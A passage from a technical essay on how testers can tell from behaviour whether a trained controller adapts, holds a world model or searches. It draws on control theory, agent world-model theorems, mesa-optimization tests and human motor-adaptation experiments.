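| $b = 3$ | 1, −2.4, −11.5, 27.6, … | 1, −2.4, 0 | 1, −2.4, −11.5, 27.6, … |

A controller can succeed in both original environments without a memory. Under the memoryless rule, a wrong command multiplies the deviation by 2.4, moving it into the next band, where the gain has the opposite sign. The controller can therefore use the drone's height in place of a memory. A second run from the same height, with any stored gain left in place, reveals the memoryless rule because the rule repeats its wrong command. Testing a new value of $b$ distinguishes the switcher from the estimator, but a switcher with more stored gains could handle that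 value too.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved a theorem about when success does require memory. The agent must reach the same situation in two environments, and the actions that are good there in one environment must be bad in the other. Let $G$ be the cost of a wrong action at that point, $\rho$ the probability of reaching it, and $\varepsilon$ the most by which the agent falls short of the best possible score in either environment. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the distributions of the agent's memory contents in the two environments must differ by at least

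$$1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho G}$$

in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the agent always reaches the point and $\varepsilon$ is a twentieth of $G$, the distance is at least 0.9. Anyone able to read the memory could then identify the environment at least 95% of the time.

This was tested in a small maze where a corridor leads to a fork, and the "up" and "down" commands are swapped in half of the runs. An agent without memory reached the correct end in 19% of runs. It could have reached 50% by always choosing the same arm, but contradictory experience in training kept it from doing so consistently. Recurrent networks reached 75% and 78%. An ordinary network that received its last three observations and actions reached 88%, so the memory that the theorem requires can be as simple as a short log.

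### Controllers that must contain a model

Control engineers have a much older theorem of this type, the internal model principle. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved it for linear systems. It concerns a controller that must follow or cancel a persistent outside signal. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states it as two assertions:

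1. If the controller is driven only by its error and the error settles to exactly zero, the controller contains a model of the process that generates the signal.
2. If the error also settles to zero after changes in the system's parameters, the controller must be driven by its error and must contain such a model.

A controller driven by its error receives no information from outside once the error is zero. It must still send exactly the command that cancels the signal at every step, so it has to generate that command itself.

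The integral controller from the first section is the standard example. A constant load requires a constant extra thrust $w$, which follows the rule $w' = w$. The controller updates its correction by $z' = z + ge$, which reduces to the same rule, $z' = z$, when the error $e$ is zero. A gust that oscillates at frequency $\omega$ follows a different rule, $w_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,w_n - w_{n-1}$. To cancel it completely, the controller needs a part that keeps oscillating at that frequency with no input.

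For linear systems, behavior can establish this mechanism, because the conclusion holds under the changes of coordinates described in the previous section. Those changes preserve the eigenvalues, which determine the frequency of an oscillation.

The controller has a model of the signal, but that model need not include the drone's mass or how the drone responds to commands. Training may have put the oscillator in the weights, so its presence isn't evidence that the network learns while it runs. Wonham lists adaptation and learning among the issues that the internal model principle leaves open. The principle's assumptions also fit trained networks poorly, because the networks' errors are usually small rather than zero and many networks receive readings other than the error. A drone with a wind sensor, for example, could cancel gusts without any oscillator, at least until the sensor drifted.

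Wonham also gives a more general version, for systems with finitely many states. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of that version, notes that it counts two world states as different only if they eventually lead to different controller states. The controller therefore "models" the world only in the sense that its states change in step with distinctions it already responds to. A follow-up post, *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, accepts the proof but lists several ways it falls short of showing that a system is built like an agent.

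The best-known theorem about regulators and models is weaker still. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". In their setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The most successful regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy.

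Suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the best regulator never randomizes in this way. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator always uses one of them. Its response is therefore a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

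Critics usually object that a function from states to responses is not what most people mean by a model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes John Wentworth, who called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading on any math paper. The function can be constant. If closing the vents keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, the best regulator always closes the vents, and this unchanging response counts as a model of the weather under the theorem. The regulator also responds directly to the state, so it never has to remember or predict anything.

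*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) defends the slogan with a different definition of "model". It proves that every good regulator has a model, but a tester learns very little from this because the model can be trivial, which accounts for cases like the vents.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a much stronger theorem. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every combination of the three. They showed how to calculate this approximation from the choices of any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals.

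The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent takes a goal as part of its input and acts deterministically. Two numbers describe its competence. The depth $n$ is the largest number of subgoals in any goal it can handle. With failure rate $\delta$, the agent's chance of success on every goal up to that depth is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

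To find $p$ for one combination, the tester gives the agent a goal that it can reach in two ways. The agent must try the action in that state a fixed number of times and get the result either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these. Suppose there are ten tries and $p = 0.7$. For $r = 6$, "more than six" succeeds with probability 0.65, so a perfect agent chooses it. For $r = 7$, "more than seven" succeeds with probability only 0.38, so the agent chooses "at most seven". A tester who raises $r$ from 0 sees the choice change at 7 and estimates that $p$ is about 7/10.

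A less competent agent gives a blurrier answer. With $\delta = 0.2$, the agent in this example must still change its choice at 7, because either mistake would cost too much. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may choose either way at 6 and at 7, so the change could come at 6, 7 or 8. In general, the error in the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $p = 0.7$, the behavior of an agent with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ reveals $p$ to within 0.07. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the error bound rises to 0.20, but raising $n$ to 1,001 lowers it to 0.06. So an agent that often fails at very long goals must still contain an accurate model. The guarantee is weakest for rare events, where an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times larger than $p$.

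The theorem does not apply to an agent that can only pursue immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer cannot infer useful bounds on these probabilities from the agent's choices.

In an experiment, agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the extracted model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

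*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The method needs this limit because an agent that chooses between the two options by coin toss achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also found a more efficient set of questions for agents that do not randomize. The agent chooses between getting the result on all of $r$ attempts and missing it on all of $s$ attempts. If $p = 0.7$, a perfect agent prefers three successes to one failure, since $0.7^3 = 0.34$ is more than 0.3. It prefers one failure to four successes, since $0.7^4 = 0.24$ is less than 0.3. Those two choices place $p$ between 0.68 and 0.72. With longer goals, the error falls as $\log n / n$, faster than the original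 $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The theorem also holds when the agent cannot see the true state, even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive. It holds because the tester still defines success in terms of true states and the agent has unlimited time. After its first choice, the agent can act at random until it happens to have tried the action often enough. The result might fail if speed mattered or if the tester defined goals in terms of what the agent observes.

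Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles partial observability by having the agent bet on its future observations. A single even-odds bet on each event cannot recover the agent's predictions, because an agent bets the same way whether the event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. If the agent instead chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, the tester can vary that chance and see where the agent switches. Nayebi's results require good performance only on average over the bets, which is easier to check than good performance on every one.

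The drone's controller takes no goals of this kind as input, so a tester can't put these questions to it. Even if they could, they would learn little about internal adaptation from the theorem by Richens and colleagues. The theorem covers an environment that never changes, so the agent may have acquired its whole model of that environment in training.

Yamin and colleagues study a closer case, in which agents must find out during a run which environment they are in. They prove that if an agent's memory contains enough information to predict its success at a rich set of test goals, it also contains enough to decode the local effects of its actions. In the maze, a decoder using the memory of one recurrent network mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. Unlike the method of Richens and colleagues, the decoder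 needs white-box access.

### A model without a search

Being able to recover a model from an agent's policy does not show that the agent uses the model to search. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Similarly, one can reconstruct much of a road map from a list of the fastest routes between all pairs of towns and their travel times. But someone who follows the list only looks up a route, and any search took place when somebody compiled the list.

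Cifuentes's proof suggests an agent of this type. For each combination of state, action and next state, it stores the value of $r$ at which its choice should change, such as 7 in the earlier example. When it receives a goal, it compares $r$ with the stored number, makes its choice, and then acts at random. It succeeds as often as any agent can, and a tester who questions it recovers $p = 0.7$. Yet it never generates or compares plans. For ten attempts at each combination in an environment with 20 states and five actions, it stores 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 numbers, about as many as the parameters in Eschmann and colleagues' drone controller.

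The switcher also steers without searching, as do the thermostat-like rules and memorized responses that *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* distinguishes from search. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, johnswentworth (2022) asks whether any kind of successful steering guarantees both a world model and a search, and treats this as an open problem.

The agent with 2,000 stored numbers can handle only the tester's questions. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handles every goal must construct its answers, and planning with a model is an obvious candidate for how it does so.

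### What size rules out

The argument from size applies to any model with many possible inputs. If each input is 100 bits, a complete lookup table needs $2^{100}$ entries, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Nobody can test them all, but a sample is enough. If a model answers 1,000 fresh random inputs correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that it is right on at least 99.7% of all inputs. No physical device could store a table covering that many inputs, so the model must compute its answers in a more compact way.

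The compact way to succeed may be very simple. Suppose the task is to decide whether more than half of the 100 inputs are 1. Counting them always gives the right answer, needs only a seven-bit counter, and involves neither learning nor search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, makes the same point about tic-tac-toe, which simple rules can play perfectly. Training need not produce an optimizer for such tasks.

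The argument from size is therefore only as strong as the tester's case that no short rule solves the task. Computer scientists have rarely proved this for natural problems. A short rule that solves the task approximately is even harder to rule out, and it could be enough for a trained model, which only has to do well, not perfectly.

### Easy and hard inputs

In 2022, a participant in an online discussion of mesa-optimization proposed a test for whether a model has learned to optimize or relies on rules of thumb. The test uses tasks where a rule of thumb works well for most inputs but a few require real optimization. A model that has learned to optimize should do about as well on those few as on the rest, while one that relies on rules of thumb should do worse on them. The tester only needs to compare the model's average loss, or error score, on the two groups. One suggested task was to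 find the number $x$ between 0 and 1 at which a given polynomial is largest.

A model that does search can still fail this test. Suppose a model evaluates the polynomial at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and picks the highest of the 11 values. This counts as search even under the narrow definition, but it does well on polynomials that vary slowly and badly on one with a narrow peak at 0.55. Any search with a limited number of evaluations has inputs like this, so a higher loss on hard inputs does not show that search is absent.

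A network that has learned a good rule can also pass the test. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Searching all possible continuations is infeasible with many large heaps, so a tester might use these positions as the hard inputs. But a simple rule always finds a winning move if one exists. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and chooses a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the player should reduce the 3 to 1. A network that had learned this rule would do equally well on small and large positions without looking ahead. How hard an input is depends on the method used to solve it, so the tester can't label inputs as hard without assuming something about the network's method.

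A reply in the same discussion suggested looking at the whole distribution of losses. If a model generates several candidates and keeps the best, its loss on each input is the smallest of several draws, which might leave a recognizable pattern. This fails in the reply's own example, where losses follow an exponential distribution with a lower average for better models. The smallest of $m$ independent draws from an exponential distribution also has an exponential distribution, with an average $m$ times lower, so a model that searches through ten candidates would look exactly like a model that doesn't search and is ten times better. Other distributions would leave a trace, but to recognize it the tester would have to know the distribution of a single candidate's losses.

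The comparison is more useful against a specific rule. Suppose a model must fill a bag that holds 10 kg with the most valuable items, and a tester suspects that it always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. The tester can offer one 6 kg item worth $9 and two 5 kg items worth $7 each. A model using this rule would take the 6 kg item first, leaving no room for either 5 kg item, and end with $9. The best choice is both 5 kg items, worth $14 together. A model that consistently gets such cases right is not using the suspected rule, though it could be using a better one. Varying how long the model can think about each case, which a later section covers, provides evidence that loss alone does not.

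## Probes that control engineers use on an unknown controller

Two rival models of a controller may predict the same output for most inputs, so a tester has to look for inputs for which their predictions differ. Control engineers have good methods for this, but they usually know the controller and want to learn about the plant, which is the reverse of the tester's situation.

### Inputs that vary enough

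Suppose a system responds to its present input and the one before it:

$$y(t) = b_1 u(t) + b_2 u(t-1).$$

A tester wants to know whether $(b_1, b_2)$ is (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1). If the input changes from 0 to 1 and stays there, the first output is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, but every later output is 1.5 in both. Noise can easily hide a difference that appears in only one reading. If the input instead alternates between 1 and −1, the output is $0.5u(t)$ in the first case and $-0.5u(t)$ in the second, so the outputs differ throughout the test.

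The alternating input separates these two systems, but it reveals only the difference $b_1 - b_2$, so (1, 0.5) looks the same as (2, 1.5). Repeating the pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 reveals both numbers. To see why, write each input above the one before it, with one column per step:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1&1\\1&1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

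The constant and alternating inputs each give a matrix of rank 1, because all of its columns lie along one line. The last matrix has rank 2, so its columns give two independent equations for the two unknowns.

Persistent excitation requires this to remain true on average over a long record. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, collect the latest $m$ inputs in a column $u_m(t)$ and call the input persistently exciting of order $m$ if

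$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} u_m(t)\,u_m(t)^{\top}$$

is positive definite, which for a matrix of this kind means that it has full rank. The pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 gives the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so it qualifies for order 2. A single jolt never qualifies, because its contribution to the average shrinks to nothing. A sine wave has order 2, and each further frequency adds 2.

Willems, Rapisarda and Markovsky proved in *A note on persistency of excitation* that one record of a linear system, with enough excitation, is sufficient to predict its response to other inputs, provided that inputs can steer the system's memory to any value. Every possible stretch of behavior of a given length is then a weighted sum of stretches from the record. This requires an order of excitation of at least that length plus the number of memory variables. A tester could therefore record a controller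 once and predict its response to a new input without estimating any internal parameters. If the prediction error is larger than noise can explain, the controller is not a fixed linear rule with the assumed number of memory variables or fewer. It may be learning, or it may be a fixed nonlinear rule.

A controller that learns needs excitation too. A drone hovering in still air gives its controller almost no information about its load, so a tester who watches it hover may see no adaptation because the controller has had nothing to adapt to.

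### Records from a feedback loop

Varied data can still mislead if they come from a feedback loop. Suppose a drone's deviation from its target height follows $y' = 1.2y + u$ plus random gusts, and the controller sends $u = -0.7y$, so that $y' = 0.5y$ plus gusts. An airframe with $y' = 0.85y + 0.5u$ would produce the same flight, as would one with $y' = 0.5y$, on which the commands have no effect. Gustavsson and colleagues give the general form of this example and point out that knowing the controller's gain doesn't help. They also note that correlation-based methods, which don't account for the order of cause and effect, can return the inverse of the controller instead of the plant.

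They proved that the engineer can solve the problem either by adding an independent, persistently exciting test signal to the command or by switching between different controllers during the experiment. Two controllers are enough for a system with one command and one measurement. With a gain of 0.9, for example, the three airframes above give $0.3y$, $0.4y$ and $0.5y$.

When the controller is the unknown, the tester should switch between plants instead. Suppose one controller sends $-0.7y(t)$ and another sends $-0.5y(t) - 0.1y(t-1)$. On the airframe with $y' = 1.2y + u$, both can bring the drone back by halving its deviation at every step, and they send identical commands while doing so. If the tester changes the airframe so that $y' = 1.4y + u$, each step reduces the deviation to 70% of its previous value under the first controller, but eventually to only 77% under the second.

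An adaptive controller complicates this method because it may change when the plant does. If no single linear rule fits the records from both airframes, the tester has ruled out a fixed linear controller. But the memoryless rule from the previous section, whose gain depends on the size of the deviation, would also produce records that no single linear rule fits, even though it never changes.

A tester with black-box access could bypass the loop by feeding prepared sensor readings into the network. But those readings would not depend on the network's commands, so a controller that learns from the effects of its commands might learn nothing, or something false. Keeping the loop closed and varying what is in it is usually better. The tester also has to plan this variation before the experiment. Gustavsson and colleagues show that when a fixed, noise-free linear regulator closes the loop, the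 tester cannot tell afterwards from the record whether the experiment was adequate.

### Four candidate controllers

The tests that follow are easier to judge against definite candidates:

- A robust controller, in this comparison, responds strongly to the present error and stores no correction.
- A switcher works as in the previous section but may hold more than two rules.
- A controller based on recursive least squares estimates the plant's parameters by minimizing its squared prediction errors. It usually gives old data less weight than new data.
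- A Bayesian filter maintains a probability distribution over the parameters and updates it with each measurement. It starts from a prior distribution and assumes something about how the parameters change with time.

The last two can be the same algorithm. If the parameters never change, the noise is Gaussian and the prior is uninformative, the Bayesian filter's best estimate is exactly the least-squares estimate with all data weighted equally. No test can distinguish them in that case, so the filter below uses an informative prior and a model in which the parameters drift.

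### Changing the environment

In the simplest test, the tester changes the plant (the system being controlled) partway through a run, perhaps by adding weight to a drone, and records the error on each attempt. An adaptive controller, unlike a robust one, should show an adaptation transient, in which the error jumps after the change and then shrinks over later attempts. A controller with an integral term can produce the same curve without being adaptive, and this is the main source of false positives. Researchers have since made similar changes to a trained robot hand.

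Doubling the target can expose internal adaptation. With a target of 1, the controller with the adjustable gain $\theta$ from the section on input-output records needed many attempts to remove its error. With a target of 2, its first error is 1 and its second is zero, because the update depends on the target multiplied by the error. A linear controller with an integral term would have exactly twice the error on each attempt that it had with a target of 1.

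A tester can also apply the same short gust to a simulated flight before and after a period with a heavy load. If the controller has adapted, it should respond differently the second time. But a fixed controller's output might also differ, because signals from the heavy-load period are still fading from its memory. To remove this effect, the tester runs each flight twice, with and without the gust, and subtracts one record from the other. For a fixed linear controller, such as the pair of filters described earlier, the difference is the same whenever the gust occurs. A fixed nonlinear controller can still produce a false positive, for example if its gain depends on speed and the drone is flying faster the second time.

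Returning to an earlier environment tests whether anything from the first visit remains. Psychologists use the term savings for faster relearning after behavior has returned to its starting point. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, explain savings in people with two memories, one slow and one fast. Each retains a fraction $A$ of its value from trial to trial and adds a fraction $B$ of the error:

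$$x_1' = A_1x_1 + B_1e,\qquad x_2' = A_2x_2 + B_2e,\qquad e = f - (x_1 + x_2),$$

where $f$ is the disturbance and $x_1 + x_2$ is the person's compensation for it. In their experiment, a robot arm pushed people's hands sideways as they reached for a target. The best fit had $A_1 = 0.992$ and $B_1 = 0.02$ for the slow memory, and $A_2 = 0.59$ and $B_2 = 0.21$ for the fast one.

With these values, a learner new to a push of 1 compensates for 0.32 of it after two trials. If the learner instead trains for a long time on that push and then gets the opposite push for four trials, its compensation falls to about zero. When the original push returns, the learner compensates for 0.59 of it after two trials, because the slow memory has kept most of what it acquired.

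A switcher can produce savings without relearning anything if it tries recently successful rules first. Savings can also appear if the tester has not fully removed the original adaptation. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, savings faded as they inserted more undisturbed trials before the disturbance returned.

An environment outside the training range can distinguish a switcher from an estimator, as $b = 3$ did in the previous section. The main false positive is a robust controller that tolerates more than its designers intended. A controller can also extrapolate with a fixed formula, such as multiplying thrust by the load's mass as reported by a sensor, which works for loads that training never included. Testers often don't know a deployed network's training range, so they can't be sure that any test is outside it.

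### Holding the error at zero

In an error clamp, the experimenter fixes the error that the learner sees, whatever the learner does. With the drone, the tester would override the sensor readings so that the drone always appeared to be exactly on target. A correction that depends on the present error then disappears immediately, while a stored correction can persist. The readings also give an estimator no cause to change its estimate, because they match its prediction that its command would bring the drone to the target.

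In *Persistence of Motor Adaptation During Constrained, Multi-Joint, Arm Movements*, Scheidt, Reinkensmeyer and colleagues (2000) clamped the errors of people who had adapted to a robot's pushes. They kept producing large sideways forces they no longer needed, and these forces faded much more slowly than when the experimenters allowed errors. The result shows that a correction persists without an error to drive it, as the output of a plain integral term also would.

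Smith and colleagues used a clamp to separate explanations of savings. One rival model also had two memories, but one handled increases in the response and the other handled decreases. Both models produce savings. They differ if the experimenter trains a person, reverses the training until the response is near zero, and then clamps the error. The rival model predicts that the response stays at zero. The model with slow and fast memories predicts a rebound, which the fitted values above make easy to calculate:

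| Moment | Slow memory | Fast memory | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|
| After long training on a push of 1 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| After four trials with a push of −1 | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.01 |
| After 2 clamped trials | 0.49 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| After 8 clamped trials | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| After 100 clamped trials | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The response is near zero at the start of the clamp only because two large memories cancel. The combined data from all 14 participants showed a clear rebound, which grew over the first 10 to 20 clamped trials and then declined. The rival model can also produce a rebound if its two memories fade at different rates, but always in the direction of the memory that fades more slowly. Smith and colleagues trained half of the participants in each direction, and in both halves the rebound was in the direction of the original training.

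This is strong evidence against the models they tested, but a later theory explains the rebound differently. In *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021), a learner stores a separate memory for each context and continually infers which context it is in. The Zuckerman Institute at Columbia University explains that a memory that seems lost can return when the learner believes the memory's context has returned, so one learning mechanism is enough. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* reproduces savings, rebound and behavior under error clamps with a simplified version of the model.

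This theory distinguishes "proper learning", which creates or updates memories, from changes in how a learner uses existing memories. The distinction matters to a tester because either could cause a rebound. A drone controller that rebounds may have fast and slow memories, or it may be a switcher that has gone back to an earlier rule.

The clamp can also cause the effect the tester is measuring. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings* points out that a clamped learner sees the same error-free outcome whatever it does. The learner might notice that its movements have become unusually accurate and conclude that the old conditions no longer hold. Vaswani and Shadmehr suggested that people's adaptation fades for this reason, and reported that it faded much less when they varied the clamped direction slightly to disguise the change.

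Brennan and Smith (2015), in *The Decay of Motor Memories Is Independent of Context Change Detection*, repeated the comparison with better controls. To disguise the clamp, they varied its direction by 2.6 degrees, which matched people's natural variation late in training. This caused large swings in the response that hid any gradual decay, so they gave a second group the mirror image of the same sequence. Averaging the two groups removed 89% of the trial-to-trial variance, and the disguised and undisguised clamps then produced almost the same decay. They also found that the earlier method for estimating when decay began was biased when the data were noisy. A tester who adds random variation to a controller's readings can use the same mirror-image method.

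Small features of a test can determine whether adaptation seems to fade. In *Persistence of adaptation following visuomotor training*, Ebrahimi and Ostry hid people's hands and gradually rotated the cursor that showed their movements. They then removed directional feedback and asked people to repeat the movements they had learned. After a 30-degree rotation, people who aimed at a single point drifted back substantially, while those who aimed at an arc, which gave no information about direction, hardly drifted. Both groups evidently still remembered what they had learned.

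A partial clamp may be less disruptive than a full one. In *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (2026), Sharma, ’t Hart and colleagues rotated a cursor by 15 degrees and multiplied the effect of people's hand movements by a factor $\alpha$. Turning the hand 15 degrees the other way cancels the rotation at $\alpha = 1$, but it takes 37.5 degrees at $\alpha = 0.4$. At $\alpha = 0$, the cursor stays 15 degrees off whatever the hand does. As $\alpha$ fell, people's corrections increasingly leveled off before removing the error. A plain integral term would keep growing until the error disappeared, so intermediate values of $\alpha$ can distinguish it from a learner whose correction is limited.

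### Long quiet stretches

A long period without excitation can change an adaptive controller even though nothing seems to be happening. Suppose the controller wants to know $\theta$ and receives measurements $y = \varphi\theta$ plus noise, where $\varphi$ is the size of its own command. Recursive least squares stores an estimate $\hat\theta$ and a number $P$ that represents its uncertainty:

$$K = \frac{P\varphi}{\lambda + \varphi^2P},\qquad \hat\theta' = \hat\theta + K(y - \varphi\hat\theta),\qquad P' = \frac{(1 - K\varphi)P}{\lambda}.$$

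The forgetting factor $\lambda$ is slightly below 1 and reduces the weight of old data. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\varphi = 1$ at every step, $P$ and $K$ both settle at 0.05, so the estimate moves 5% of the way toward each new measurement. If $\varphi$ is then 0 for 100 steps, the measurements carry no information about $\theta$, but $P$ still grows by a factor of $1/0.95$ at each step and reaches about 8.4. When $\varphi$ returns to 1, $K$ is 0.90, so the estimate moves 90% of the way toward a single noisy measurement.

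A Bayesian filter doesn't have to overreact like this. Suppose the filter's model has $\theta$ drift 1% of the way back to its average at each step, and the filter also starts from $K = 0.05$. After the same quiet period, $K$ is only 0.14, because the filter's uncertainty can't exceed that of its prior. Meanwhile, its estimate has moved almost two thirds of the way back to the average. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* applies the same idea to people by treating a one-minute break as 15 trials without feedback, during which uncertainty gradually grows.

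The tester applies a small disturbance, leaves the drone hovering in still air, and applies the same disturbance again. A stronger correction the second time suggests that the controller has an estimator whose uncertainty has grown. The main cause of false positives is a physical change during the wait, such as a cooling motor or a weaker battery. A transformer, such as the walking controller that Liu and colleagues trained, can also respond differently because old data left its context during the wait.

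### Drift, bursting and the Rohrs counterexample

Adaptive controllers can also fail in distinctive ways. In 1983, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that widely studied algorithms could become unstable under ordinary conditions. Their controller adjusted two gains to make a plant imitate the model $3/(s+3)$. (In this notation, $s$ stands for taking the rate of change.) The designers assumed a simple plant, $2/(s+1)$, but the simulated plant was

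$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The second factor is a fast, heavily damped response of the kind that any real machine has and designers often leave out. The results depended on the target and on the disturbance added to the measured output:

| Target | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | None | Stable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
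| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3, constant | Settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the system responds half a cycle late, so corrections reinforce the error. The last two failures come from parameter drift. The controller changes a gain at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by the measured output. When the target is 0, the error and the output are the same number, $e$, so the rate is proportional to $e^2$, which is never negative, and the gain can only move in one direction. A small error that the controller can't remove therefore pushes the gain steadily toward instability while the output looks stable.

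Persistent excitation matters here because a constant target gives information about only one combination of the two gains. The controller can move both gains far along the other combination with little effect on the output. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) reports that excitation plays a major role in such failures and describes ways to prevent them.

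Sometimes the failure corrects itself, in a pattern engineers call bursting. When the gains drift far enough, the system begins to oscillate violently. The oscillation is a rich input, so the estimator quickly finds good gains again and the output becomes calm until the gains drift again.

Drift and bursting could be useful signs of adaptation, because a stable loop with a fixed linear controller doesn't suddenly fail after an hour of unchanged conditions. The timing of the failure provides another check. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving the disturbance should make the failure take four times as long. An integral term that builds up until a motor reaches its limit can also cause a late failure. But the integral grows in proportion to the error, so halving the disturbance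 should only double the time.

A burst does not prove that a controller is learning, because some fixed nonlinear systems with no estimator also stay calm for long periods and then erupt. The absence of drift is even weaker evidence against learning, since engineers have modified adaptive controllers to prevent drift, and training would tend to eliminate networks that crash. If a network's hidden values pass through $\tanh$, no gain stored in them can grow without limit. It would also be foolish to test for this kind of failure outside a simulator.

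### Comparing the candidates

The table gives the most likely behavior of each candidate. Recursive least squares has a forgetting factor here, and the Bayesian filter uses a model in which conditions drift back toward an average.

| Test | Robust controller | Switcher | Recursive least squares | Bayesian filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step change | Same small error on every attempt | Large error, then a sudden improvement | Error shrinks gradually | Error shrinks, faster when the filter is less certain |
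| Same input at different times | Same response | One of a few responses | Response changes with the estimate | Response changes with the estimate and with time |
| Return to an earlier environment | Same as the first visit | Sudden return to an earlier rule | Relearns at about the original speed | Relearns faster if it remembers several contexts |
| Outside the training range | Larger error, perhaps instability | Lasting error or endless switching | Adapts if the plant's equations keep their form | Adapts, slowly if the prior made the change unlikely |
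| Error held at zero | Correction disappears immediately | Correction persists | Correction persists | Correction fades |
| Long quiet stretch | No change | No change | Overreacts to the next error | Reacts somewhat more strongly |

Real networks can combine these designs, so the two tests that would tell the pure designs apart may not be enough. Holding the error at zero would identify a pure robust controller or Bayesian filter, and an environment outside the training range would separate the other two. But an integral term that slowly leaks would also fade while the error is held at zero, and a switcher with a hundred rules might handle every environment the tester tries. Testing many loads within the normal range at least sets a minimum on the number of rules a switcher would need, since it needs a separate rule for each distinguishable settled response.

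### Choosing the best input

Once the tester has written down two rival models, they can calculate which input separates them best. Suppose both models predict the output with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If one of them is correct, the logarithm of the odds in its favor grows over $T$ steps by an average of

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat y_A(t) - \hat y_B(t)\big)^2,$$

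where $\hat y_A$ and $\hat y_B$ are the two predictions. The best input makes this sum as large as possible within whatever limits safety imposes.

For the systems (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the predictions differ by $0.5\,(u(t) - u(t-1))$. If the input must stay between −1 and 1, the difference is largest when the input alternates between those limits. With $\sigma = 1$, odds that start even then reach about 20 to 1 after six steps on average. The pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 takes twelve steps because half of them repeat the previous input. The alternating input is better for telling these two systems apart, even though it is not exciting enough to determine both coefficients. An input that is good for measuring a model's parameters may therefore be poor for comparing two models.

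The rival models usually have adjustable parameters of their own, which the tester doesn't know. A fair test lets the rival use the parameters that imitate the first model most closely, so the tester looks for the input $u$ that achieves

$$\max_u\,\min_\beta\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat y_A(t) - \hat y_B(t;\beta)\big)^2,$$

where $\beta$ stands for the rival's parameters. This is why Smith and colleagues needed to train people in both directions. With one direction, the rival model could have imitated the rebound by letting one of its memories fade more slowly.

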